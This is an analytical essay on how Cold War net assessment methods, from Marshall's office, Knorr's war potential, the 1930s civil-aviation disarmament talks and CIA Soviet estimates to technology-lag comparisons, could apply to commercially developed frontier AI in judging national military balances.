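# Treating privately developed frontier AI as part of a national military balance

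## What does net assessment compare?

Net assessment is a method of comparing the military strength of rival states over the long run. Analysts count weapons and troops, and study how each side organises and trains its forces, what its economy can sustain, and where the trends of past decades point. They then judge the military balance, which is the relative ability of two sides to achieve their aims against each other in a stated contingency, such as a Soviet attack on West Germany or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The method developed inside the US government during the Cold War, when the rival was the Soviet Union and governments owned or directed nearly everything being compared, such as missiles, divisions, shipyards and arms factories.

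Artificial intelligence fits net assessment badly, mostly because commercial companies build and own the most capable models and choose what to develop, whom to serve and what to release. Whether and how an assessor can count these models towards a country's military strength depends first on what the method compares.

### Marshall's description

The usual description of net assessment comes from Andrew Marshall, an economist who joined the staff of the US National Security Council in 1972. In memoranda from 1973, quoted in Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010), he described it as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He wanted the comparison to include doctrine, training, logistics and the likely performance of equipment in different environments. He also wanted it to cover how each side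 designs and buys its weapons, and how those practices affect cost and delivery times.

Marshall wanted net assessments to diagnose problems and leave recommendations to others. Senior officials should learn from an assessment whether the United States had a problem, how large it was, whether it was growing, and what caused it. Skypek treats this focus on diagnosis as one of two features that distinguish net assessment from other defence analysis. The other is that the assessor studies both sides together. Unlike an intelligence estimate of a threat, which describes the opponent, a net assessment also covers American forces, programmes and policies, including their weaknesses.

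Skypek follows the political scientist Eliot Cohen in dividing an assessment into four parts: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He explains them with two invented neighbouring countries, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows, it buys the munitions, and its position against Orange changes sharply. Someone who had followed only the yearly purchases might have missed the build-up, so assessors look at trends over decades. They also read Green's air doctrine for signs of a move from defence to offence, since the same aircraft can serve either. Orange has the stronger army and navy. This is an asymmetry, an area where one side holds a comparative advantage, and it shapes how each country would prepare for and fight a war.

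Assessors use scenarios to extend the comparison into the future, often by twenty to twenty-five years. They commonly play these out as war games, in which a Blue team represents the United States or its allies, a Red team represents the adversary, and a Control team acts as referee. The players have to make decisions under constraints like those of a real government. The games also guard against mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent shares one's own view of the situation.

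Net assessment has no fixed procedure. When Marshall proposed a national programme in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that the concept was ill-defined and that civilians should not make military assessments. Skypek, an admirer, concedes that the field has no textbooks and that people learn it largely by apprenticeship. Many simply defined it as "what Andy Marshall does", according to *Measures of Power* (2019), a tribute from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This is a weakness, because two competent assessors can draw different conclusions from the same facts, with neither able to show where the other went wrong. The lack of a set method also leaves room for new kinds of evidence, but anyone who wants to add a company's AI to the balance has to argue for it from the purpose of the comparison.

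### Power against whom, and where?

Marshall had worked out much of that purpose before an office for net assessment existed. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), a paper for a political science conference, he began by admitting that almost nobody had an adequate way to make such estimates. When people said that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, for example, he often could not tell what they meant, because other countries' forces had grown too. An estimate of power becomes useful when it concerns how well one country's forces could deal with another's in a particular contingency. He was not even sure that power can be ranked, because A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

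Most published estimates took the easier course of listing men under arms, weapons of each type, divisions, ships and budgets. Marshall called this an "evasion" of the problem, since such a list doesn't show what happens when the forces meet. Distance, bases and supply lines often matter more than the quantities listed. He cited one attempt to do better, a map showing how far into Asia the United States and China could each support a given number of units at a standard level of activity over the existing transport routes. The line where the two were equal ran rather far into the continent, contrary to views he often heard.

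His example of a misleading list was the German attack of 1940, which succeeded brilliantly against French and British forces of roughly equal size and equipment. Skypek points out, however, that the Allies had more forces overall but fewer in the sector where the Germans made their main breakthrough, so counting the forces in that sector would have helped. He adds that the side with more forces usually won the wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. An assessor who ignored numbers would therefore do worse than one who used them badly. But numbers have to be part of an estimate that also covers location, doctrine and the quality of command.

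Marshall also distinguished industrial capacity from military power, which is what existing forces can do against a given opponent. Some analysts measured how many people a country could mobilize and how much modern equipment its factories could produce for its forces. In his terms, they were describing military potential, the resources a state could later turn into forces. He found these measures "extremely crude" and allowed that they might serve as inputs to an estimate of military power, but not as estimates in themselves. Potential is still part of the assessor's job. Department of Defense (2026), the Pentagon's official register of senior posts, records that a directive required its director of net assessment to compare American "military capabilities and military potential" with those of other countries. A commercial AI model that no armed force has yet adopted therefore fits in an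 assessment as military potential. An assessor needs evidence that forces can use it before counting it as military power.

The paper also describes how military planners tended to match their opponents item by item, buying bombers because the other side had bought them, even where air defences would have served better. Marshall read this as an unspoken estimate of power, in which symmetrical forces count as equal. The same habit hampered arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces in central Europe. Each side could have let the other monitor what it feared most, but nobody proposed this trade, and the delegates spent their time trying to persuade each other. Ranking the best American AI model against the best Chinese one is the same sort of comparison, and an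 easy habit to fall into. It may be worth making, but it isn't enough to predict a military outcome.

### How organisations really behave

Even a good calculation of who would win a war tends to assume that both sides handle their forces equally well. Marshall observed that real wars are full of human error, bad doctrine and stodgy planning. He thought the most crippling gap in the subject was the lack of any useful way to predict what governments and military organisations will do.

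He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, had tried to reconstruct how Soviet forces developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. The record did not fit the standard explanation that Soviet leaders held a doctrine and bought weapons to suit it. Military debate stagnated under Stalin, yet nearly all the programmes for atomic weapons, missiles and air defence began then. During several years of lively debate after his death, the forces changed very little. When a tank marshal argued against spending more on rockets, Western readers took it as his considered opinion, though he was probably speaking for the tank forces in a fight over money. The results of a planning game at RAND supported the same conclusion. Players designed forces for the two sides that were far too tidy, with old and ineffective systems disappearing much faster than they do in reality.

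Marshall looked for a better model in research on business firms, particularly Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Large organisations consider the few options that their lower levels send up and often take the first satisfactory one. They organise their work to avoid uncertainty, and they draw overconfident lessons from single episodes. Marshall used these findings to understand armies. An assessor of AI has to apply them both to the company that builds a model and to the military that might adopt it.

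Organisational inertia makes military forces easier to forecast. Most of each year's military budget continues programmes from earlier years, so a country's forces change slowly, and Marshall thought that current decisions largely settled their shape for the next four or five years. He doubted that anyone could forecast well beyond that without understanding how the organisations decide. A commercial AI company, by contrast, may replace its best model several times in four or five years.

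### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon gave Marshall his own office, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), in 1973, after an agreement between Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger. He ran it until January 2015, and James Baker succeeded him. It was never large. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), by former staff member Andrew Krepinevich, gives it about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million. In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley questioned whether the Pentagon still needed the office and asked what net assessments it had produced since 2007. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it disestablished. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* described his memo the same day. The memo reassigned the staff, ended the research contracts and gave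 the deputy secretary thirty days to plan a rebuilt office. The Pentagon's spokesman promised that the new version would fit the department's strategic priorities, according to *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025). That October a *Washington Post* headline said that Hegseth had restored the office and downgraded it. But the Department of Defense register for August 2026 still lists the directorship as disestablished, with no successor to Baker. The headline and the register could both be right if the new head ranks too low for the register, which is not presented as complete. As of December 2026, it is unclear from the public record whether the restored office makes the kind of assessments that Marshall's did.

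### What the companies hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models are computer programs that have learned from vast amounts of text and other data, and a single model can write software, analyse documents or plan a task. An AI company here means a commercial developer of such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in the United States and DeepSeek or Alibaba in China.

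Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Controlling the weights is therefore the closest equivalent in this field to possessing a weapon, except that someone can copy the weights without taking the original from its holder.

Companies handle the weights in several ways. An internal model is one a company has built and may use itself but has not released, so outsiders may not know it exists. With a hosted model, customers send requests over a network to computers the company runs or rents, and the weights stay there. The company can refuse a customer, restrict certain uses or withdraw the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company has published. Anyone with the hardware, including a foreign army, can run it, and the company cannot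 recall the copies.

An army that counts a tank owns it, knows roughly what it can do, can order it into battle, and can be confident that the enemy does not have the same one. A frontier model, by contrast, belongs to a company's shareholders. Most of its customers are civilians, soldiers on both sides may be using it or something close to it, and the company will probably have a better one within months. Whether a military can decide how a company's model is used is already a practical question. American service members use generative AI tools through a Pentagon service called GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a public fight between Pentagon leaders and Anthropic over the terms of use for its model Claude, after which the department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

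An assessor has to find out which models exist, including internal ones that may be stronger than anything on sale, and who may use them. A government has assured access when it can use a company's model for the purpose it needs, when it needs it, including in war. A peacetime contract may provide much less than that. Marshall faced a similar difficulty with allies, whose interests can diverge in a crisis. The assessor must also ask who else has the model or an equivalent, because a capability that both sides hold may give neither an advantage.

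The last factor is the fielding delay, the time between a company developing a capability and the armed forces using it effectively. If one country's companies are six months ahead of its rival's, but its forces take a year longer to put a new model to use, its soldiers will get the capability six months after the rival's do.

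## How did past assessments count industry that could be turned to war?

Governments were trying to estimate military potential long before commercial AI models existed. Analysts have argued for a century about whether and how to count car plants, airliners and chemical works, which serve civilians in peacetime but can serve an army in war.

### Knorr's war potential

Klaus Knorr of Princeton University published *The War Potential of Nations* in 1956. War potential meant the resources a country had not yet put into its armed forces but could mobilize in a crisis or war. Most writers on the subject had looked at manpower and industrial output. Knorr also included motivation, which determines how much of its output a country will give to its forces, and administrative competence, which determines how efficiently officials turn that output into equipped units.

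*Military Power Potential*, an encyclopedia article that draws on his book, uses the same three headings and explains why total output is only a rough guide to military potential. Between two economies of the same size, the one whose civilian factories already make things close to what an army needs has more potential, as does the one whose workers and plants can change products quickly. Motivation also matters a good deal. Knorr (1957), in *The Concept of Economic Potential for War*, noted that the main industrial countries gave 40 to 50 per cent of their national product to the Second World War at its height, while the United States gave about 14 per cent at the height of the Korean War. The lower figure reflects how much Americans were willing to give to a limited war more than how much their economy could produce.

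Industrial potential counts only if there is time to mobilize it. Germany's output of combat munitions in 1939 was a fifth of its 1944 output, according to figures that *Military Power Potential* takes from Knorr, and American production also took several years to reach its wartime peak. Countries overrun in weeks never got to use their potential. Many analysts thought that nuclear weapons had made the concept obsolete, because the decisive attacks would come within days and destroy much of the industry too. The article argues that potential still matters in long non-nuclear wars and in arms races, where it ranks the ability to keep inventing as the most valuable resource. An assessor therefore has to assume a length for the war before judging how much a factory adds to military power.

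### Airliners and disarmament

In 1926 a League of Nations commission began preparing for a general disarmament conference. France wanted any limits to reflect what each country could mobilize as well as the forces it already had. According to *Disarmament No Nearer*, a newspaper report of the time, the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, got this into the commission's plans in May with the support of Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy. The New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) said that by October the commission had endorsed, over British and American objections, the French view that manpower and industry must count.

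France was right that a country with a small army and a large chemical industry is more dangerous than its army suggests, but it applied this argument selectively. Chirouf (1988) concludes in *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930* that soldiers and technical experts designed the French position to protect France's own forces. Conscription had given France about five million trained men it could recall, and its delegates refused any limit on them. Trained reservists are about as close to existing military power as potential gets, yet France wanted to exclude them while counting foreign industry. French officials also counted home and overseas forces separately. By excluding the 270,000 men they said the colonies needed, they reduced the French total for 1924 from 674,000 to 404,000.

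Civil aircraft were the hardest case. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) would have limited the number and total horsepower of each government's military aeroplanes without counting civil ones. In return, governments would have promised not to ask manufacturers for military features in civil aircraft, not to prepare those aircraft for weapons in peacetime, and not to subsidise airlines that existed mainly for military purposes. Any military aircraft or staff lent to an airline would still have counted as military. The draft was less strict about shipping, and allowed governments to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns of up to 6.1 inches.

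France considered promises inadequate for aircraft. When the conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, its war minister, André Tardieu, proposed to put civil aviation under international ownership and create an international police force. The French delegation set out its reasoning that April in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). Fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to turn it into a military one, so no country could safely limit its air force while its neighbours' airlines kept growing. The remedy had three parts:

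- International unions of states would own all transport aircraft above a certain weight, and international companies would fly them.
- Countries would forbid their own citizens to build or keep civil aircraft above that weight.
- The League could requisition the unions' aircraft at any time, and member states would promise never to do so.

The French left the weight blank. They conceded that weight might be the wrong test and that a limit on engine power might also be needed.

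In July 1932 the conference adopted the outline of this idea, with publicity and regulation for all civil aircraft and an international regime for those above the limits, but the details proved much harder to settle. In October, *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (de Madariaga, 1932) recorded that a subcommittee had drafted rules on equipment, staff, subsidies and publicity but had not yet dealt with supervision or the international regime. The conference's air experts had also failed to agree on which weapons were offensive. In Britain the senior minister Stanley Baldwin, who had warned that "the bomber will always get through", favoured abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation internationally. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes him speaking of this without much hope.

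Geography also divided the governments. According to the news report *Regulation of Aviation*, the British delegate Anthony Eden argued in February 1933 that nobody could abolish military aircraft without international control of civil ones, and the American delegate replied that his country's position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. That April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States rejected the scheme for regions outside Europe, as the British foreign secretary later told Parliament (Hansard, 1934). France's intentions were also in doubt. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archives to support a contemporary's claim that the planners behind Tardieu's proposal did not intend to disarm.

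Germany left the conference in October 1933. The plan for civil aviation was still with the air committee in June 1935, when Eden told the Commons that pressing for new talks would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935). By then Germany had quickly rebuilt its air force, using the aircraft industry and commercial airlines that the Treaty of Versailles had left it when it banned military aviation. The French had been right about the danger, whatever their motives, but nobody had found a way of counting airliners that governments with different geography and airlines would all accept.

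### Measuring the Soviet economy

During the Cold War the United States had a different reason to study civilian industry. It could observe many Soviet weapons, but it also wanted to know how long the Soviet Union could go on building them. The usual measure was the defence burden, the share of national output that goes to the military:

defence burden = military spending ÷ gross national product (GNP)

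The military burden is military spending as a share of GNP, and both figures were uncertain. Suppose spending is 12 units and GNP is 100, a burden of 12 per cent. If GNP is really only 75, the same forces impose a burden of 16 per cent, and the country has much less left for investment, consumers or further weapons. An analyst who counts every tank correctly but misjudges the output of farms and steel mills will therefore misjudge the burden.

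Soviet statistics were too sparse and unreliable to settle either number, so the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its own estimates. Noren describes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* how the agency's economists searched Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers, estimated the growth of each sector, and added the sectors together. They found that industrial growth had slowed from 8.6 per cent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 per cent in 1960–63, roughly two percentage points below the official claims. These findings did a lot to calm fears that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States.

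The agency also used this work to check military forecasts. When one intelligence estimate projected very large numbers of Soviet bloc fighters and missiles, CIA economists objected that building them would slow heavy industry and require a far bigger electronics industry than anyone expected. Setting an upper limit on claims about future power in this way is probably the most dependable use of industrial potential.

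Marshall thought the agency was getting the burden wrong. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (Long 2018) reviews the dispute, including a later article in which Marshall and Abram Shulsky argued that Soviet producers inflated their results. Glassmakers with targets set in square metres, for example, made thinner glass. The state also fixed weapons prices by decree and held down soldiers' pay through conscription, and some activities that looked civilian supported the military. An analyst who corrected for all this had little hard data to cite, so the estimates that were easier to defend tended to make the Soviet economy look better than it was.

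In 1976, after obtaining new information, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8 per cent of GNP to 11–13 per cent. Noren attributes about 90 per cent of the increase in estimated rouble spending to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and very little to the discovery of larger programmes. The same army was costing the Soviet Union far more than Washington had believed, which made the country's long-run position look worse. Many officials and senators concluded instead that they could not trust the CIA's numbers.

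The agency then made a mistake in the other direction. Until 1982 it kept reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. In 1983 it announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976.

By 1986 the CIA was also counting the cost of supporting Soviet allies, which RAND economists had studied with money from Marshall's office. Its estimate for the late 1970s and early 1980s rose to 16–18 per cent. After the Soviet collapse, the historian Irina Bystrova attributed about 25 per cent of the economy in the 1980s to the military-industrial complex. The two figures may not cover the same things, but if hers is right, the CIA's estimate was still about a third too low. Long agrees with Marshall about the estimates before 1976 but judges the later ones less harshly, because by the mid-1980s policymakers knew that the burden was straining the Soviet economy. That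 standard is reasonable, since an estimate can miss the level by a third and still be useful if it gets the direction right.

### Harrison's four foundations

Interest in mobilization has returned since the war in Ukraine showed how fast armies use up their stocks. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defines mobilization readiness as the ability to convert a nation's resources into military power at speed and scale. It lists four foundations of readiness, which are broader than Knorr's in some places and easier to measure in most.

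| Foundation | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Economic strength | Economic growth compared with growth in military cost per service member; government spending, revenue and debt as shares of the economy; yearly financing needs; interest rates on government debt |
| Workforce capacity | Size of the working-age population; rules on who may serve; conscription; skills |
| Industrial capacity | Raw materials, energy and stockpiles; how much industry can make and how long it takes to make more; capacity to innovate |
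| Political will | Polling on threats, institutions and leaders; income inequality |

Harrison refuses to combine these into one score. Any of the four can become the bottleneck, and an average would hide it. A country with sound finances but no spare munitions plants could score respectably and still run out of shells. A single score would also require deciding how much public debt offsets how many skilled welders, and he sees no defensible way to set such weights. He instead suggests warning bands, with which an analyst might, for instance, flag government spending when it moves more than one standard deviation from its historical average. Estimates of industrial capacity should start from what a particular war would consume.

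His history of American mobilizations shows that in each war the government could draft soldiers much faster than it could equip them. Nearly two months after the Civil War began, the Union government had bought no muskets and its Springfield armoury was making only 2,500 weapons a month. The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, but its troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until the summer of 1918. Even then, American factories had made only 10 per cent of the artillery and tanks those troops used and 20 per cent of the aircraft. In the Second World War, industry had a head start from supplying the Allies, but some recruits still trained with sticks for guns.

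These delays include recruiting, contracting and political hesitation, so they overstate the time needed for retooling alone. But *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for the US government's emergency agency, concluded that mobilizing industry would take substantial time however good the plans were. It also found that existing arms plants had mattered less in major mobilizations than new and converted ones. Civilian firms were reluctant to disrupt their normal business without some assurance of payment, especially before the fighting started.

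### Is a model like a factory?

A car plant that switches to tanks needs new tools, new suppliers and retrained workers, and for months it may produce little of anything. A general-purpose model needs no such retooling, because the weights that help a company write software can immediately help an army do the same. In this respect a model is closer to the airliner of 1932, which the French feared because so little separated its civil use from its military use. Adoption still delays fielding, since armed forces have to connect the model to their own networks, test it and learn to use it, but they can do much of this work before a war.

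AI models and tanks differ even more in how they are produced. The thousandth tank takes nearly as much steel and labour as the first, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and the copy can be ready at once. Counting models like tanks or factories therefore makes little sense, because one model may serve a single office or an entire army.

The hardware that runs the copies limits the army. Each computer can handle only so many requests at a time, and adding computers takes chips, buildings and electricity. Harrison suggests that data-centre capacity may come to limit how far a military can expand its forces and how intensively they can operate. He offers no figures for this forecast, but the reasoning is sound. The older methods still work fairly well here because data centres are slow to build and fixed in place, so an assessor can ask how much capacity a country has and how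 quickly it could add more.

Data centres may even be easier to convert than factories. Harrison notes that half-empty plants look wasteful in peacetime but provide the spare capacity a country needs in war. Even a busy data centre can provide some spare capacity, because the same machines can run military work without modification. The government would need the authority to displace civilian customers, who would lose access to those machines. Expanding beyond the existing machines would bring back the usual industrial delays, because someone has to manufacture the chips and build the power supply.

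The comparison between wartime factories and AI models is weakest on who can use them. A factory in Detroit supplied the United States and its allies but not Germany. Both sides may have access to the same model, depending on how its owner releases it and who manages to copy it, so an assessor cannot credit it to one country without checking whether the other has it too.

Knorr's condition about time also applies differently to AI models. In a war lasting three weeks, a convertible factory contributes nothing, while a model that forces already use contributes from the first day. A better model that only a company has might contribute within the same three weeks if the company agrees, hardware is available and the soldiers already know how to use its predecessor. Factories, including those that make chips, matter if the war lasts three years.

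## How did past assessments count civilian technology?

During the Cold War, American assessors usually expressed a lead in computing or electronics as a ranking or a number of years, because they could not count it as they could a factory's output of trucks or tanks. In the early 1960s the Department of Defense bought most of the world's advanced electronics, but by the mid-1990s it made up less than one per cent of the American market, according to *The Information Technologies and Defense* (Goodman, 1996), a Stanford University study.

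Goodman argues that this shift helped the United States. By the mid-1970s IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation were making about 10,000 computers a year, mostly for civilians, and this larger market advanced computing faster than the Pentagon could have managed or afforded alone. American forces used the results in weapons that the Soviet Union couldn't match. The Soviets had excellent mathematicians and could concentrate resources on submarines or missiles, but little technology passed between their military industry and their civilian economy. By the end of the Cold War the American advantage extended even to tanks, a Soviet strength since the 1930s.

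Goodman wrote after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but assessors in the 1970s and 1980s had to judge the value of a commercial lead while the competition was still going on.

### The Pentagon's twenty technologies

By the mid-1980s the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering was publishing a yearly chart that compared the United States and the Soviet Union in twenty technologies, using information from the intelligence agencies. Each technology appeared in one of three columns (United States superior, equal, Soviet Union superior), with an arrow if the position was changing. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) contains two versions of the chart.

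The United States led in fifteen of the twenty technology areas. These included computers and software, microelectronics and telecommunications, where civilian customers mattered a great deal, as well as "robotics and machine intelligence". The United States did not lead in directed energy (mainly lasers), mobile power sources, fluid dynamics, conventional warheads or nuclear warheads.

The chart covered only technology that was "on the shelf", meaning ready for use in a new system, and left out weapons that each side had already deployed. Each entry averaged a broad field, so an American lead in computing could hide a Soviet lead in some part of it. The chart also did not show who owned a technology or whether the armed forces could get it.

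A covering note in the CIA file used the chart more carefully than a simple count of fifteen to five, by applying it to a single project, a space-based defence against ballistic missiles. The Soviets were strong in directed energy and power sources, but such a defence would also need computers and sensors, where they were far behind, so they did not seem able to compete. The ranking has some military meaning when it is used to find a country's weakest technology among those a particular weapon requires.

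### What does a five-year lag mean?

In a secret 1983 estimate, NIE 11-12-83, US intelligence agencies judged that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was generally about five years behind the West's. The Soviets led the world in chemical warfare and parts of directed-energy research, but were as much as fifteen years behind in some important areas of computing. In microelectronics, their lag had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to perhaps three to five. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) includes the estimate's summary.

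These figures concern technology that was ready to go into a weapons programme. Deployment usually took another five to twelve years, and the two sides did not take equally long. The Soviets modernised their weapons often, and moved computer technology into deployed systems an average of six years faster than the United States did. The lag in what forces actually use therefore depends on both delays:

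lag in fielded technology = lag in available technology + (Soviet fielding delay − American fielding delay)

With a computing lag of five to fifteen years and a fielding delay six years shorter, Soviet forces would have been between one year ahead and nine years behind. The six years is an average across systems, so this range only illustrates how much of a lead a military can lose by fielding technology slowly. The analysts claimed no more than a partial offset.

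Even a reliable figure for fielded technology would be little help in predicting who would win a battle. According to the notes to the estimate's comparison table, a technological lag does not make a weapon inadequate for its mission. Soviet engineers had often combined older technology with good design and high production rates to produce weapons as effective as some modern Western ones, or more so. The notes also state that the analysts inferred some of the detail behind the entries. They consulted American experts on the state of the art in only four fields: microelectronics, computing, guidance and navigation, and lasers.

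The forecast had a larger gap on the American side. It assumed a strong US research effort, but the analysts said they had not studied the future advances. When private companies are making those advances, a comparison that covers both countries has to include the companies' plans.

The two governments also differed in their authority over technology. A decision at the level of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, could legally assign any organisation or individual in the country a role in a weapons programme. Soviet planners therefore had nearly assured access to a weaker technology base, while American planners had a stronger base but less power to direct it. Measuring the American lead in years leaves out this difference in authority.

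### Getting technology into use

Marshall's office had already begun studying how well each side used its technology. In May 1976 RAND held a two-day workshop for him in Washington, with thirty-two commanders, officials, research planners and analysts. The prospectus described two rivals with fairly fixed military resources, and predicted that who was ahead at the end of the century would depend largely on which of them made better use of new technology. It also noted that little work existed on the subject. *Workshop on Asymmetries in Exploiting Technology as Related to the U.S.-Soviet Competition* (deLeon and Digby, 1976) contains four of the papers.

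Robert Love, a historian at the US Naval Academy, examined how the British, American and Japanese navies adopted aircraft between the world wars. He reported that most historians blamed Britain's decline in naval aviation on the Admiralty's lack of full control over its air arm from 1918 to 1937. The American and Japanese navies kept aviation within their own organisations and did better. Treaties that limited battleships also encouraged all three navies to develop carriers and submarines. All three had access to the technology, so organisation and incentives must explain the difference in their results.

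The other papers dealt with later stages of the same problem. John Burke, a retired army colonel, studied how army weapons development and tactics affected each other. J. A. Stockfisch considered whether fighting capability behaves like the output of a production process, with predictable results from given inputs, and found that the politics and economics of buying weapons undermine the idea. James Digby of RAND listed eight characteristics of precision-guided weapons that could make forces much more effective if commanders exploited them. All four wrote about military organisations and uses, but their lesson applies at least as strongly to commercial technology, which usually comes without a military doctrine or an office responsible for adopting it.

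The Air & Space Forces Association's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) covers a February 1988 panel at which Robert Everett, chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, said that America's commercial sector was flourishing but its military sector was centrally planned and had some of the same burdens as the Soviet one. He said the United States had "technology running out of our ears" but struggled to build and field it. John Welch, the Air Force's head of acquisition, added that the country couldn't keep up with its own needs for military software. Everett still preferred America's problems to the Soviet Union's. His account fits Goodman's, since a military can benefit greatly from a commercial lead and still waste much of it.

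### Japan's commercial lead

Japan led in several civilian technologies in the 1980s but was an American ally, so it did not fit a two-sided US-Soviet comparison. In a University of California, Berkeley, study, *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, Vogel (1989) asked what Japan's commercial strength meant for the military balance. Between 1978 and 1986 Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 to 45 per cent, while the American share fell from 54 to 43 per cent. Vogel compared American and Japanese technology in twenty areas, alongside the Pentagon's comparison of American and Soviet technology. He judged the United States and Japan roughly equal overall, though he warned that any such result depends on which qualities the assessor values.

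Vogel concluded that Japan was already a military power, because it could tip the global balance in either direction. By sharing technology with both civilian and military uses, Japan could help the United States and its allies gain lasting superiority over the Soviet bloc, but a few transfers to the Soviet Union could undermine the American lead. The National Intelligence Council had expressed a similar worry in 1983, noting that Japanese microelectronics and computers could help the Soviets even more because the Soviets modernised their weapons so often.

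Vogel also thought that Japan could become a military superpower within ten to twenty-five years if it chose to speed up its military build-up. He wrote that its ambitions were limited "only by politics". The twenty-five years ended in 2014 without Japan becoming a military superpower, so the political limit mattered a great deal. His own figures suggest that gaps in technology also limited Japan. In 1985 it had 51.1 per cent of the industrial countries' export market in electronics but only 0.5 per cent in aerospace, where the United States had 60.6 per cent.

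American forces were already relying on Japanese firms in some areas. An executive at a large US defence contractor told Vogel that the Pentagon had made his company order a chip-making machine from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer never met the specification at any price, and the contractor bought from Hitachi, as it had originally planned. The US government also stopped Japan's Fujitsu from buying Fairchild, an American chipmaker that did important defence work, although Fairchild already had a French owner. An assessment that credited Hitachi's machines only to Japan would have missed their contribution to American weapons, but crediting them to the United States required assuming that Japan would keep selling them.

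### Asking the companies

The Long Term Strategy Group's *Technology Transfer Net Assessment* (2012) records a workshop held for ONA, Marshall's office, on 20 December 2011. The participants discussed whether the United States should share more military technology with friendly countries near China. Sharing would give those countries more capable forces for the money they spent, but China might steal the technology from them. Existing policy asked only whether the recipient could protect a technology as well as the United States did. The group wanted to weigh the gain against the loss, and proposed measuring the recipient's lead over the hostile country in fielded technology:

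new lead = old lead + years the recipient gains − years the hostile country gains

Suppose a friendly country is two years ahead of its rival. If a transfer moves it forward four years and theft moves the rival forward one, its lead grows to five years, and the transfer is worthwhile despite the theft. If theft instead moves the rival forward six years, the lead disappears.

The difficulty is estimating how quickly each country can absorb the technology. The report suggests two methods. One uses national indicators, such as research spending and cultural similarity to the country that developed the technology. The other looks for specific expertise in particular firms or government bureaus. For example, South Korea moved quickly into memory chips in the 1990s because its companies already knew how to mass-produce consumer electronics to a high standard. The second method needs more data but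 is better suited to frontier AI, where national averages may be a poor guide to a handful of companies. Participants in the discussion also stressed the knowledge that experts never write down, which a thief does not get from stolen hardware or documents. Using stolen model weights may require much less of this knowledge, since a thief with suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how to train one.

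Participants recognised that civilian uses often led the development of technology relevant to defence. They agreed that American firms were the best source on which technologies were becoming important and how foreign competitors were doing, but expected firms to present whatever evidence suited their commercial interests. The government should therefore hear from companies with competing interests, promise to protect their confidential data, and build trust over time while managing conflicts of interest.

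That advice is sensible for judging a sale that one company wants and another opposes, but it works less well when the whole industry wants the same answer. Although the leading AI companies compete, they might all gain if officials believed that China was catching up and that the government should respond by spending more on AI. An assessor would need some evidence from outside these companies.

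### Net technical assessment, 1974

Net technical assessment compares two sides' standing in a particular technology and in its military uses. In *Net Technical Assessment*, Hawxhurst (1974) tried to turn it into a procedure, under a Pentagon contract that began in June 1973. Officials were then using a comparison of 167 technology areas, which Hawxhurst described as qualitative and limited to the current situation. He wanted to forecast each country's future standing and help decide which research to fund.

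He offered two versions. One starts with a technology and looks for systems it might make possible. The other starts with a military system and has fourteen steps. His team tested this second version on heavy-lift helicopters.

The first three steps are to state the mission broadly, list other systems that could perform it, and choose a measure of performance. An assessor studying a rifle, for example, would define the mission as stopping enemy soldiers, so that lasers and other weapons could be considered as alternatives. These steps work whoever owns the technology, and they are useful for AI because they make the assessor name a military task before comparing models.

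In steps four to eight, the assessor divides each system into subsystems, decides how to measure them, identifies their technical problems, lists possible solutions, and traces the technologies those solutions need. Much of this depends on published work. Hawxhurst's team had trouble even with helicopters and power systems, because they found no single public source that covered a field's past, present and likely future. The search is harder when companies keep their methods secret, and it may entirely miss a model that a company uses only internally.

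Step nine is a forecast of each technology in both countries. Hawxhurst expected rivals to follow similar learning curves at different times, so the leader could use its own experience to predict what the other side would do next. This assumes that the government knows what its own side has learned. If the knowledge is inside a company, a rival can surprise officials by doing what an American company did a year earlier. Hawxhurst also observed that improvements in performance often came first in military technology and spread to commercial markets later, as speed did from combat aircraft to airliners. With frontier AI, an assessor would have to reverse that rule and use commercial models as the early sign of military ones.

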